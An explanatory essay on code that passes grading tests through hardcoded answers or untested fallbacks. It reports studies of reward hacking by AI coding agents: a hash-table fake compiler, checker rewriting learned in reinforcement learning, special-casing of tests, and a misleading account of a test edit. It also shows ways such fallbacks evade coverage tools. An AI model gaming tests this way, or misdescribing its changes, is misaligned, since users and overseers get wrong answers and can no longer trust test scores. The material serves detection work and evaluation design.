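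Readers also disagree about what deserves the label. *BAITBENCH* (2026) compared two model judges with human reviewers on machine-learning tasks, using cases chosen because they were hard to classify. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases.

### Openly partial solutions

In the program that prints 0, Claude admits in a comment that the general case is missing. Gabor and colleagues accept that a heuristic might be a desirable "best effort" when a model cannot solve the problem. But a person who runs the program on a larger input without opening the file gets 0 with no hint that it is a guess.

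An honest stub can make the gap impossible to miss:

```python
def fallback(n):
    raise NotImplementedError("only n = 10, 100 and 1000 work")
```

Behind the guard this scores 3 out of 3, exactly like version B. But anyone who calls `count_primes(50)` gets an error message instead of a wrong number. The program is just as incomplete as version B, and much safer to use. (Putting the function inside the exception handler from the earlier example would undo this, because the handler would turn the error back into a 0.)

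The author can also state the limits in the documentation or in the message that comes with the finished work, as long as the statement is accurate and reaches the program's users. "All tests pass" is true of both stubs, so it does not help anyone choose between them.

An agent's openness can also mislead a reviewer. Deshpande and colleagues found that model judges often cleared a hack because the agent had admitted a flaw in its code or because the user had accepted the result. Admitting a flaw is a good reason to think better of the agent, but the code still gives wrong answers. Explanations may also be false. In one *IMPOSSIBLEBENCH* example, Claude Opus 4.1 changed correct code to satisfy a faulty test and described the change as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

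Agents may be more forthcoming if they have somewhere to report a problem. Gomez gave the eight newer models a tool for reporting faulty tests to an independent authority, and the cheating rate fell from 23.6% to 15.0%. Adding a written policy against hardcoding and editing tests lowered it to 5.3%. With both measures in place, hardcoded runs fell from 50 to 4, and the share of problems solved stayed about the same, at 52.5% compared with 50.6% without them. The agents were reporting faults in someone else's tests, so the experiment did not test whether they would admit that their own fallback does not work.

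## How selection by test score produces bad fallbacks

Before language models could write useful code, researchers built systems that tried many changes to a program and kept one that passed the tests. Most of the changes these systems kept were wrong, and usually passed by removing code that no test needed.

### Automatic program repair

A program repair system starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It looks for a change to the code, called a patch, that makes every test pass.

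One such system, GenProg, starts by making random patches to the lines that the failing tests execute. A patch can delete code or copy code from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg runs the tests on each patched program, favours the patches that pass more of them, and combines and alters those to make new ones. It stops when a patch passes every test or when time runs out. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

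Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked those patches and patches from two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They reran the tests, compared the outputs with the correct ones, and then determined whether each passing patch fixed the bug. They also built their own system, Kali, for comparison.

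| System | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that passes the tests | Bugs with a correct patch | Passing patches that only remove functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | none before this study | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

(In 36 of the 105 cases the developers had deliberately changed what the program does, so there was no real bug to fix.)

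The graders checked so little that many of the reported repairs did not actually pass the tests. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not what it output. The test script for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched copy, so a bad patch could crash the script. GenProg's grader accepted some of these crashes as passes.

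After the graders were fixed, nearly all the patches that still passed had the same effect as deleting one block of code or inserting one early exit. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature and no test used the feature normally, so removing the feature was enough to pass. In one case, libtiff had a faulty check against numbers too large for the computer to store. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

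Kali can only remove functionality, by forcing a condition to be always true or always false, deleting a statement, or inserting an early return such as `return 0`. An early return turns the rest of a function into something like version B of `count_primes`. Kali still found passing patches and correct patches for at least as many bugs as the other three systems.

Better tests can reject a wrong patch, but they lead to a correct one only if the search can produce it. Qi and colleagues repaired the graders, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. They added two more tests to catch those, and GenProg then found no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely have produced a correct patch. Another repair system could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only 3 of those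 patches were in GenProg's search space.

*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Automatically generated extra tests often changed which patch a repair system produced but were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones.

### Patches that pass one set of tests and fail another

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the same problem using two independent sets of tests for six homework assignments from a beginners' programming class. The model answers ran from 13 to 24 lines. The instructor wrote one set of tests from the assignments' requirements, and a code-analysis program generated most of the second set from the model answers.

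They ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) on 778 buggy student programs, using the instructor's tests to guide the repair. GenProg found a patch that passed those tests for about 60% of the programs, and TrpAutoRepair did so for 57%. The median patch from each system passed only 75% of the second set of tests.

The tools did the most damage to programs that already passed most of the instructor's tests. Repairing one of these was more likely to make it fail tests in the second set than to make it pass more of them. Patches were better when the tools used more of the instructor's tests, and much worse when they used the automatically generated tests.

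The students also overfitted. They could see how many of the instructor's tests they passed but not the tests themselves, and their final versions often failed tests from the second set. The tools did no worse than the students. The programs were tiny and written by novices, so the comparison is weak evidence about professionals, but it shows that people can fit code to a score without seeing the tests.

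### SpecBench

Coding agents can choose from a far wider range of programs than GenProg could, including correct ones. The SpecBench benchmark (Zhao et al., 2026) shows what happens when a search picks among an agent's programs by test score.

The benchmark has 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. It has 1,779 visible tests, which each check one feature by itself, and 2,783 held-out tests, which each combine several features. In the database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables, another groups rows, and another filters groups, while a held-out test does all three in a single query. Each task comes with a reference program that passes both sets of tests, so a perfect score is possible.

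Zhao and colleagues call the difference between a program's pass rates on visible and held-out tests the reward hacking gap, although ordinary bugs can cause it as well as cheating. A small gap doesn't always mean the program works well, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source tool that can run many different models. An outer search program repeatedly asked the agent for a new version of the code and decided which version to build on. In one search method, AIDE, the program asks the agent to improve or debug the version with the highest visible score, or to start a new draft.

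Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. With Claude Code, the average gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

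Longer searches did not reliably help. In earlier experiments on making GPU programs faster, Zhao and colleagues compared how often the code ran faster by itself with how often it also sped up the training of a whole model. The gap between these success rates grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. One trick was writing code that was fast only for a few input sizes.

They also tried asking the model to review its own history for signs of cheating each time the score improved. On the GPU tasks, this cut the share of runs that improved only on the visible measure from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of algorithm problems, that share rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

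### The C compiler with no fallback

The clearest case comes from a task to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex worked under AIDE with 46 visible tests, and another 299 were held out.

Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed about half the visible tests. Later in the same run, it instead used GCC, a standard C compiler already on the computer, to compile and run the visible test programs. It stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, keyed by a hash (a short fingerprint) of each program's text.

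The new program "compiles" a file by hashing it, finding the matching entry, and writing instructions that print the stored output. It never analyses the C code, so changing a single character of a test program would normally make it fail.

| Program | Lines | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of stored outputs | 2,900 | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

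AIDE chose the table because it compared only the visible scores. In the formula for P, S is the set of visible test programs, T is the table, and there is no working G. Version B at least returns a number for other inputs.

The real compiler lost because it was far from finished. If it had passed 98% of the visible tests, AIDE would have chosen it. A general program usually gains points gradually, as its author works through the difficult parts, while the table gets nearly all of them at once. Selection by visible score is therefore most biased against general code when the task is hard and the general code is half done.

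### Missing connections between special cases

Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits like the table were rare. More often, an agent had written separate code for each feature and nothing to connect the pieces. One database program had separate handlers for joins, grouping and filtering. Each handler passed its own tests, so the program scored 100% on the visible tests. But the grouping handler could not find columns that came from a join, so a query that used both failed, and the program passed only 35% of the held-out tests.

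The fallback here is bad even though the code contains no stored answers. The handlers are special cases for simple queries, and the shared code that should deal with everything else is missing. Zhao and colleagues do not think the agent did this on purpose, because improving one feature test at a time naturally leads to this result.

Zhao and colleagues then showed the agent tests that combine features, leaving the held-out tests unchanged. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, an improvement of about three of the task's 11 held-out tests. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to pass a larger set of tests with conflicting requirements for tightly connected code. On several other tasks the gap hardly changed. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that can already do the work but lacks the signal, and can backfire when the work is too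 difficult. GenProg had the same limitation.

### Claude's C Compiler

People can also miss a fault like this while supervising the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler (CCC), a 186,000-line program, under continuous human supervision. The project used the GCC torture test suite, more than 900 C programs that compiler developers use to check their work, and CCC passes all of it.

On the SpecBench compiler task, CCC passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents working alone under AIDE was 55 points. Almost all of CCC's failures were on invalid C programs. It accepted, without an error message, programs that pass three arguments to a function that takes two or declare the same variable twice in the same scope.

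The torture suite, as CCC's developers used it, contains only valid programs. Code to reject invalid programs would not have raised the score, and CCC mostly lacks it. Zhao and colleagues call this "reward hacking", which seems harsh because nobody had stored answers or tried to cheat.

The 14.5 points probably understate the problem. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 come from the torture suite itself, so they were not new to CCC. If CCC passed all of those, it passed only about two thirds of the other 149.

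### How cheating spreads in reinforcement learning

Unlike AIDE, which chooses among finished programs, reinforcement learning changes the model that writes them. Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code to study how cheating emerges during this training.

In Khalifa and colleagues' game, the model gets some numbers and a target, and has to reach the target by arithmetic, using each number once. It can edit two files, one for its answer and one with the function that checks the answer. It can win honestly by finding a correct expression, or cheat by rewriting the checker to accept anything or replacing the target with a number it can reach. The researchers could detect this cheating exactly, because they kept the original problem and checked each answer against it.

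They first trained eight small open models directly by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the check. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the game.

The next experiment added a common preparatory step in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which passed because o4-mini had rewritten the checker when it could not find a solution.

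That was enough to make some of the previously honest models cheat. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of problems in the final evaluation, and it got worse at solving the game honestly as the cheating spread. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and some smaller models cheated on fewer than 20% of problems. When the share of cheats in the examples was raised to between 5% and 20%, three small models cheated more, and one reached about 80%.

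Rewriting the checker always earns the reward, while an honest attempt at a hard problem often fails, so training favours this cheat just as it favours copying answers.

### From rewriting tests to storing answers

To see whether models that had learned to change the checker would also write bad fallbacks, Khalifa and colleagues tested three of them on HumanEval. They measured the share of solutions passing the visible tests that their AI judge flagged as cheats. That share rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. It reached 17% for Qwen3-8B. On harder problems from the website LeetCode, the shares after training were 10% to 14%.

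In one of these problems, the function should return the largest number that divides n evenly and is smaller than n. The two visible tests used 3 and 7, both prime, so the right answer was 1 each time. Qwen2.5-7B wrote a function that returns 1 for every n and added a comment saying it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. The function has no table or guard, and it is right for every prime and wrong for every composite number.

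Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general willingness to exploit the tests. This is plausible, but the HumanEval prompt had the same format as the game, with a solution file, a test file, and a statement that the model would get a reward only if the test passed. The models might cheat less when the request looks different. The judge was also imperfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81 against human labels.

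The most effective remedy was to use the exact check to remove the cheats from the 15,599 examples before training. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the games honestly, more than with any other measure. Reducing the reward for detected cheating also worked, and the largest reduction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Both remedies require a better way to identify cheats than the test score.

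### What developers report

Anthropic described similar behaviour in the system card it released with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found. During testing, the model occasionally wrote special cases to pass tests, most often by returning the expected values directly and sometimes by changing the tests.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually added special cases for failing tests only after it had written a general solution, run the tests and debugged the failures, often several times. Special-casing was more likely when the tests contradicted each other or when unusual inputs did not fit a general rule. The model often marked the special cases with a comment. User testing had not found the behaviour because it is infrequent in normal use, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*.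 Anthropic found that instructions to write general solutions made the behaviour less common.

A program written this way differs from the original `count_primes`, where no test reaches the fallback. Suppose the author starts with version D, which is wrong for primes, and the grader has tests for 7, 10, 100 and 1000. D passes the last three by itself and fails on 7. The author then adds one special case:

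```python
def count_primes(n):
    if n == 7:
        return 4
    return sum(1 for k in range(2, n) if is_prime(k))
```

The code passes all four tests, and three of them check the fallback. But the author added the special case because the remaining test failed, so the only test that could expose the bug no longer reaches the fallback. A reviewer who sees that most tests run the general code could easily trust it too much.

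By the time of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic distinguished two of these habits, hard-coding and special-casing. In the definitions Taucher (2025) quotes in a forum discussion, hard-coding has its usual meaning, and special-casing means writing solutions that are not general enough. The table in version A is therefore hard-coding, but A as a whole is not special-casing, because its fallback is correct.

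Anthropic also measures cheating with impossible coding problems. A model can pass such a problem only by cheating, so the share it passes is a direct measure of how often it cheats. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

| Model | No special instructions | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
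| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than any earlier Claude model in this test, but the improvement may be smaller than it looks. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, and 40 attempts per rate is the smallest number that would produce them. If the test was that small, the difference between 45.0% and 37.5% is three attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties, which is a judgement about the model as a whole and not a cheating rate.

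Impossible problems show what a model does once it is stuck. Most real tasks have a solution, and how often a model gives up depends on the task and the model's ability. A model that writes bad fallbacks on 20% of impossible problems could therefore write them much less often in everyday work.

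## Branch coverage: does any test reach the fallback?

You can't tell from a model's cheating rate whether one program has a bad fallback. The easiest check on a single program is to find out whether the grading tests ever ran the fallback. A coverage tool records which parts of a program run during the tests and compares them with the parts that could have run.

### How a coverage tool works

coverage.py, a coverage tool for Python, works in three phases. First it runs the program with a monitor attached, which programmers call instrumenting the code. Python notifies the monitor each time it executes a line. To measure branches, the monitor stores pairs of line numbers, each made up of a line and the line that ran just before it. If the guard is on line 10 and line 12 runs next, it stores (10, 12). The tool then analyses the source code without running it and lists every line and every pair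 that could occur. Finally it compares the two lists and reports what is missing.

For compiled languages, the compiler usually adds the counting code. The developers of SQLite, a database library written in C, measure coverage with gcov. The compiler options that gcov needs change the compiled program, so the developers use this run only to check their tests. They then recompile with the normal options, run the tests again and compare the outputs. A difference points to a compiler bug or to C code whose behaviour the language leaves undefined.

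A grader needs two runs because instrumented code can be much slower. Under a six-second limit like EvilGenie's, a correct program that normally takes five seconds might fail while the tool is recording coverage. The score should come from the normal run, and the coverage from a second run with a longer limit.

### Statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC

Here is version B again, written without a separate fallback:

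```python
def count_primes(n):
    result = 0
    if n in STORED:
        result = STORED[n]
    return result
```

The three grading tests run all five lines, so statement coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, is 100%. But the guard is true in every test, so the tests never check the case where it is false and the function returns 0. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of a program's conditions that the tests produce. The guard has two outcomes and the tests produce one, so branch coverage is 50%.

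A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), matters when a guard has several parts:

```python
if n < 2 or n in STORED:
```

Tests with n = 10 and n = 50 make this condition true once and false once. If a tool treats the condition as a single unit, that is full branch coverage, although `n < 2` was false both times. MC/DC also requires that each part take both values and that the tests show each part can change the result by itself. Adding n = 1 achieves this, because 1 and 50 differ only in the first part, 10 and 50 differ only in the second, and the result changes each time. A condition with k independent parts needs at least k + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2ᵏ.

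SQLite's developers say the two measures are nearly the same in C. The compiler gives each part of an "and" or "or" condition its own jump, and gcov counts the jumps.

### The report for versions A to D

With the original `count_primes`, where the guard and the fallback are on separate lines, coverage.py reports that the guard was never false. Neither the line that calls `fallback` nor the body of `fallback` ran. The result is the same for all four versions. The tool's percentage counts lines and branch destinations equally. The tests run three of the four lines in `count_primes` and reach one of its two branch destinations, so the function scores 4 out of 6, or 67%, whether the fallback is correct or a stub.

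The coverage report therefore shows only that the tests never ran the fallback, which may still be correct. A reviewer who thought the fallback 70% likely to be correct should still think so, but she now knows that the three passing tests don't support that estimate, and she knows which line a new test has to reach.

She should read the list of lines that never ran and pay little attention to the percentage. In a 1,000-line program, a one-line stub that never runs in any test would lower statement coverage only to 99.9%.

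Coverage also exposes the version that switches to a poor approximation above 1000, because its last line appears in the report as never run.

If the grader adds a test for n = 8, all four versions reach 100% branch coverage, and versions A, C and D pass the new test. Full coverage shows only that some test reached each outcome. Version D with a special case for 7 is wrong for every other prime, even though tests for 7, 10, 100 and 1000 run every line and make its guard both true and false.

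The coverage.py tool can record which test ran each line, which would show that only the test for 7 used the special case. That is a good reason to try a few inputs that resemble 7. SQLite's developers use a macro called `testcase()` to mark conditions that the tests must make both true and false, even if the program never branches on them. The SQLite source code contains 1,184 of these marks, many for boundary values. A similar mark for "n is prime" would reveal that no test of the general code uses a prime, but a reviewer who thought of that condition could simply test a prime.

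### When the report misses a bad fallback

Every function in the next table returns 0 for any input outside the stored answers and scores 3 out of 3, but only the first produces a warning.

| How the author writes the function | What coverage.py reports |
|---|---|
| guard and fallback on separate lines | fallback never ran |
| `return STORED[n] if n in STORED else 0` | everything ran |
| `return STORED.get(n, fallback(n))` | everything ran |
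| separate lines, with an exclusion comment on the fallback | everything ran |

The second function has the whole choice on one line. According to coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement*, the tool identifies a branch by its source and destination lines, so it can't detect a branch that starts and ends on the same line. A Mastodon user posted a one-line `if` whose second half never ran and asked why it got 100%. The project's account, coveragepy, replied, "It can't report about a branch from 1 to 1." The tool's newer measurement method has the same limit. Python can now notify coverage.py separately about each side of a jump, but the tool's source code shows that it converts these notifications back into pairs of line numbers.

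Other languages have similar gaps. Alexandrescu reported one for D in 2014, in *-cov does not account for inline conditionals*. Splitting the condition over several lines avoided the problem, but he objected that "coverage analysis shouldn't require code reformatting". Jones, in *Support `||` and `&&` operations in coverage*, notes that Ruby's branch coverage ignores the "or" and "and" operators, so the right-hand side can count as covered without ever running. According to JaCoCo's *Coverage Counters*, that Java tool can separate two outcomes on one line because it works from compiled instructions instead of source lines.

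A reviewer can rewrite a one-line conditional as an ordinary `if` and `else` before measuring coverage. This is harder for `STORED.get(n, 0)`, which has no visible condition. Python's dictionary code chooses between the stored answer and the default, and coverage.py does not measure that code.

The third function is the one-line version with `get`. It runs the fallback in every test and discards the result, so the coverage record is accurate.

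The fourth function uses the comment `# pragma: no cover`, which programmers add to code they don't want coverage.py to count. If one of the two outcomes of an `if` carries this comment, the tool no longer treats the `if` as a branch. The comment has honest uses, and the programmer and the reader of the report normally want the same thing. In graded code, though, the author benefits from a clean report, so the grader's owner should remove these comments, and any exclusions in the tool's settings files, before measuring.

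With exception handlers, a broken program can even have higher coverage than a correct one. The function described earlier tries the fallback first and looks in the table only if the fallback crashes. If a one-line fallback crashes on every input, the tests run every line, including the handler, and the program gets full marks and full coverage. With the correct version A, the handler never runs, so coverage is incomplete.

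Coverage tools can't detect missing code. For example, Claude's C Compiler mostly lacks code to reject invalid programs, and only a comparison with the specification would reveal this.

### Tests written by the solution's author

Authors often deliver their own tests along with the code, and running these can raise coverage without checking anything. Suppose the author of version B adds this one:

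```python
def test_larger_input():
    result = count_primes(50)
    assert result is not None
```

The test reaches the fallback, which returns 0, and branch coverage rises to 100%. The test passes because its assertion, the statement that checks the result, accepts any number.

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked at how often coding agents write tests like this. They collected 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code had written for 2,807 public GitHub projects. They combined the agent's changes to each test file in each request, which gave 86,156 sets of changes, and searched the added lines for assertions. A script sorted the sets into eight categories, three strong and five weak. The strong categories include comparing a result with an expected value and checking that the right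 error occurs. The weak ones include having no assertion and checking only that a result exists.

In 80.2% of cases the changes contained only weak checks or none. That figure overstates the problem, because the script examined only added lines. An agent that changes one line of an existing test file may leave dozens of good assertions untouched, and the script would count none of them. For new files, where every line is an added line, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also wrote 65% of the pull requests, so it weighs heavily in the total. The requests are from December 2024 to July 2025, and newer agents may do better. On a sample of 384, the script's category agreed with the human label 86.7% of the time.

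A strong check can also be wrong. An agent could run version C on 50, see 25, and write a test that expects 25. Banik and colleagues' script would count this test as strong because it compares a result with a value. They cite experiments in which assertions written by language models often recorded what the code did instead of what it should do, so the tests passed even when the code had a bug.

Even careful authors tend to test only what they had in mind while writing the code. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three services and compared the agent's own tests with tests from a second agent that had not seen the first one's work. The second agent's tests detected more faults, although a few of those tests had wrong expected answers. Using a model from a different company for the second agent did not improve detection.

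Coverage should therefore come from the grading tests alone. If a tool combines them with the author's tests, the reviewer can't tell whether a test she trusts ran a given line. She should also check what the grading tests compare. With test scripts like libtiff's, which mostly ignored the output, a fallback could return a wrong result and still pass.

### What coverage is worth

Many teams set a coverage target, such as 80%, because they assume that tests with higher coverage find more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this assumption on five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' tests, 1,000 at each size, and measured each subset's coverage and how many mutants it detected. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change.

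Subsets with higher coverage generally detected more mutants. But larger subsets both cover more code and detect more mutants because they contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only subsets of the same size, the relationship weakened. They measured it with a rank correlation, where 1 means that coverage and detection rank the subsets in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation fell from between 0.80 and 0.85 to about zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files.

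Statement coverage, branch coverage and a measure even stricter than MC/DC ranked the subsets in nearly the same order. The US aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software, and Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the requirement may raise costs without improving quality.

These results are a good argument against coverage targets, but coverage is still useful for finding a fallback that no test reaches. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using it to identify poorly tested parts of a program. A test cannot detect a wrong answer from code it never runs, whatever the average correlation. They also excluded any mutant that the developers' full test suite missed, assuming that it behaved exactly like the original program. If no test reached a fallback, they would have excluded every mutant of that fallback, and those are the faults that matter most here.

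Their comparison may also be the wrong one for someone judging a single set of tests. At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues presented *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), a study of roughly 200 open-source projects, each with one developer-written set of tests. They report that coverage did predict how many mutants the tests detected, and that statement coverage predicted it best. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) returned to the question of test-set size and proposed a way to estimate how likely a set of tests is to detect a given fault.

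Banik and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hossain and others that found gaps of up to 51 percentage points, in mature test suites, between the share of code that tests execute and the share whose results they check.

SQLite's developers are much more positive about coverage. Their tests reach 100% branch coverage and 100% MC/DC of the core library, and they call full coverage extremely effective at finding and preventing bugs. Few of the subsets in the Java experiment came near such levels, and some earlier studies found a benefit only at those levels. But SQLite has about 590 times as much test code as program code and uses many other methods, so no one can tell from its record how much coverage contributed. Its developers think the effort would probably not be worthwhile for a typical application.

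### Untested error handlers

The best evidence that unreached code does damage comes from error handlers, which, like fallbacks, take over when the normal path fails. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. In 48 of them, which they call catastrophic, all or most users lost service or data. Of these, 92% happened because the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly.

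They divided the 48 catastrophic failures by how hard the fault was to find:

| Cause | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Trivial mistake in the error handler | 35% |
| Handler so wrong that running it once would expose the fault | 23% |
| Complex fault in the error handler | 34% |
| Not caused by error handling | 8% |

Coverage is most useful for the roughly 11 failures in the second row. Any test that reached those handlers would have revealed the problem, so a report of the lines that never ran would have led directly to them. Most of the trivial mistakes were handlers that ignored the error or only logged it. One was a stub in the sense used here, with only a logging statement and the comment "TODO", and it took down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

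Full coverage of the handlers would probably have missed many of the complex faults, because those handlers were correct for most errors and wrong for a few. The sample also leaves out the many errors that handlers dealt with correctly, so it can't show what share of untested handlers are bad.

Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the handler and working backwards to a test that triggers it. This can be difficult in their systems, since some handlers run only after a rare sequence of events. It is easy for `count_primes`, because any number other than 10, 100 and 1000 reaches the fallback. They also wrote a program that searches source code for the three trivial patterns without running it. On nine systems it found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and the developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these.

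### Code that should never run

Some code never runs because it guards against something that should not happen, such as a list having a negative length. A coverage report lists this defensive code alongside the stubs, and a reviewer who treats every unexecuted line as suspicious will waste time and annoy careful authors.

A rule that demands 100% coverage makes this worse, because the easiest way to comply is to delete the defensive code. SQLite's developers found that code built for full MC/DC tends to have fewer defensive checks and to be more vulnerable to fuzzing. A coverage target would also encourage a worse change to `count_primes`. If the author deletes the fallback and leaves only `return STORED[n]`, the function has no branches and gets 100% coverage.

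SQLite keeps its defensive code and labels it. Developers put `NEVER()` around a condition that they expect always to be false and `ALWAYS()` around one that they expect always to be true. These macros have different meanings in three builds of the program:

| Build | What `NEVER(X)` does |
|---|---|
| Release | evaluates X normally, so the defensive code still protects users |
| Most testing | stops the program with an error if X is true |
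| Coverage measurement | becomes the constant "false", so there is no branch to count |

The developers run the tests on all three builds and expect identical results. Both `NEVER()` and a `no cover` comment remove a line from the coverage report, but only `NEVER()` also checks the author's assumption that the condition is never true, because the testing build stops if any test makes it true.

Such a label would be false for the fallback in `count_primes`, because the specification allows any n and a testing build would stop as soon as someone tried n = 11. A reviewer can sort the lines that never ran by asking whether any input the specification allows could reach each one. If so, the grading tests have a gap, even if the author calls the code defensive. If not, a label that the tests can contradict is reasonable. In a large program the answer is often unclear, because an author may sincerely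 believe that a condition can't occur and still be wrong. The testing build can show that this belief is false if a test triggers the condition, but it can't show that the belief is true.

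## Mutation testing: would any test notice if the fallback changed?

A coverage report shows whether the grading tests ran the fallback, but a test can run code without depending on what the code returns. A tester can check for this by deliberately putting a mistake in the fallback and running the tests again. If they all still pass, they would have missed the same mistake by the author. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed a systematic version of this, which programmers call mutation testing.

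### Operators, mutants and scores

A mutation tool has a list of operators, rules for making one small change to a program, such as swapping a plus for a minus, adding 1 to a number or deleting a statement. The tool applies one operator in one place to produce a mutant, then runs the tests on it. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives, and the programmer writes a new test that distinguishes it from the original. *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing* (Cummings, 2019) summarises the 1978 scheme, in which this continues until the tests detect every mutant.

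The usual measure of a set of tests is the mutation score:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input, so no test can kill it, and the mutation score formula leaves it out of the denominator. Tools often can't identify equivalent mutants, in which case they divide by the total number of mutants.

Suppose `count_primes` keeps its original guard, its fallback is the correct version A, and a tool makes four mutants of that fallback. The table shows which mutants the three grading tests catch, and which ones three new tests, unseen by the author, would catch.

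| Change to the fallback | Tests for 10, 100 and 1000 | New test for 50 | New test for 7 | New test for 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `n + 1` becomes `n` | survives | survives | killed | survives |
| `n + 1` becomes `n + 2` | survives | survives | survives | killed |
| the loop starts at 3 instead of 2 | survives | killed | killed | killed |
| each prime counts as 2 instead of 1 | survives | killed | killed | killed |

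The grading tests kill none of the four mutants. Adding the test for 50 kills two, adding 7 kills a third, and adding 12 kills the fourth. Each surviving mutant can suggest what to test next. The mutant with `n` in place of `n + 1` is version D, and only a prime input can kill it. The mutant with `n + 2` goes wrong only when the number after n is prime, as it is for 12.

### Reaching a fault is not enough

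A test detects a fault only if it reaches the faulty code, the fault changes the values the program is working with (infection), and that change carries through to an output the test checks (propagation). Richardson and Thompson (1987) analysed testing methods in these terms in *An Analysis of Test Data Selection Criteria Using the RELAY Model*, because a test can execute a fault without causing an error, and later computation can mask an error that did occur.

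Coverage measures only whether the tests run the code. In the table, the test for 50 runs the mutant that has `n` in place of `n + 1`. The loop now stops at 49, but 50 isn't prime, so the count is still 15 and the test passes. The test for 7 fails because the loop stops at 6 and misses a prime.

With the original guard in place, the three grading tests never reach the fallback, so every mutant of it survives. In this case, mutation testing gives no information beyond the coverage report.

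Mutation testing adds a lot in the eager version, `STORED.get(n, fallback(n))`, where coverage is complete but Python discards the fallback's result. The mutants infect the program's state but survive unless they crash or never finish. For example, if a tool changes `n + 1` to `n / 1`, Python produces a float, `range` rejects it, and all three tests fail.

Mutation testing can also expose an untested fallback in a one-line conditional, whose branches coverage.py can't measure separately. In `return STORED[n] if n in STORED else 0`, a tool can change the last 0 to 1, and no grading test fails. The same goes for the default in `STORED.get(n, 0)`. If a grader barely checks the output, as with libtiff's test scripts, mutants survive even when their errors reach the output.

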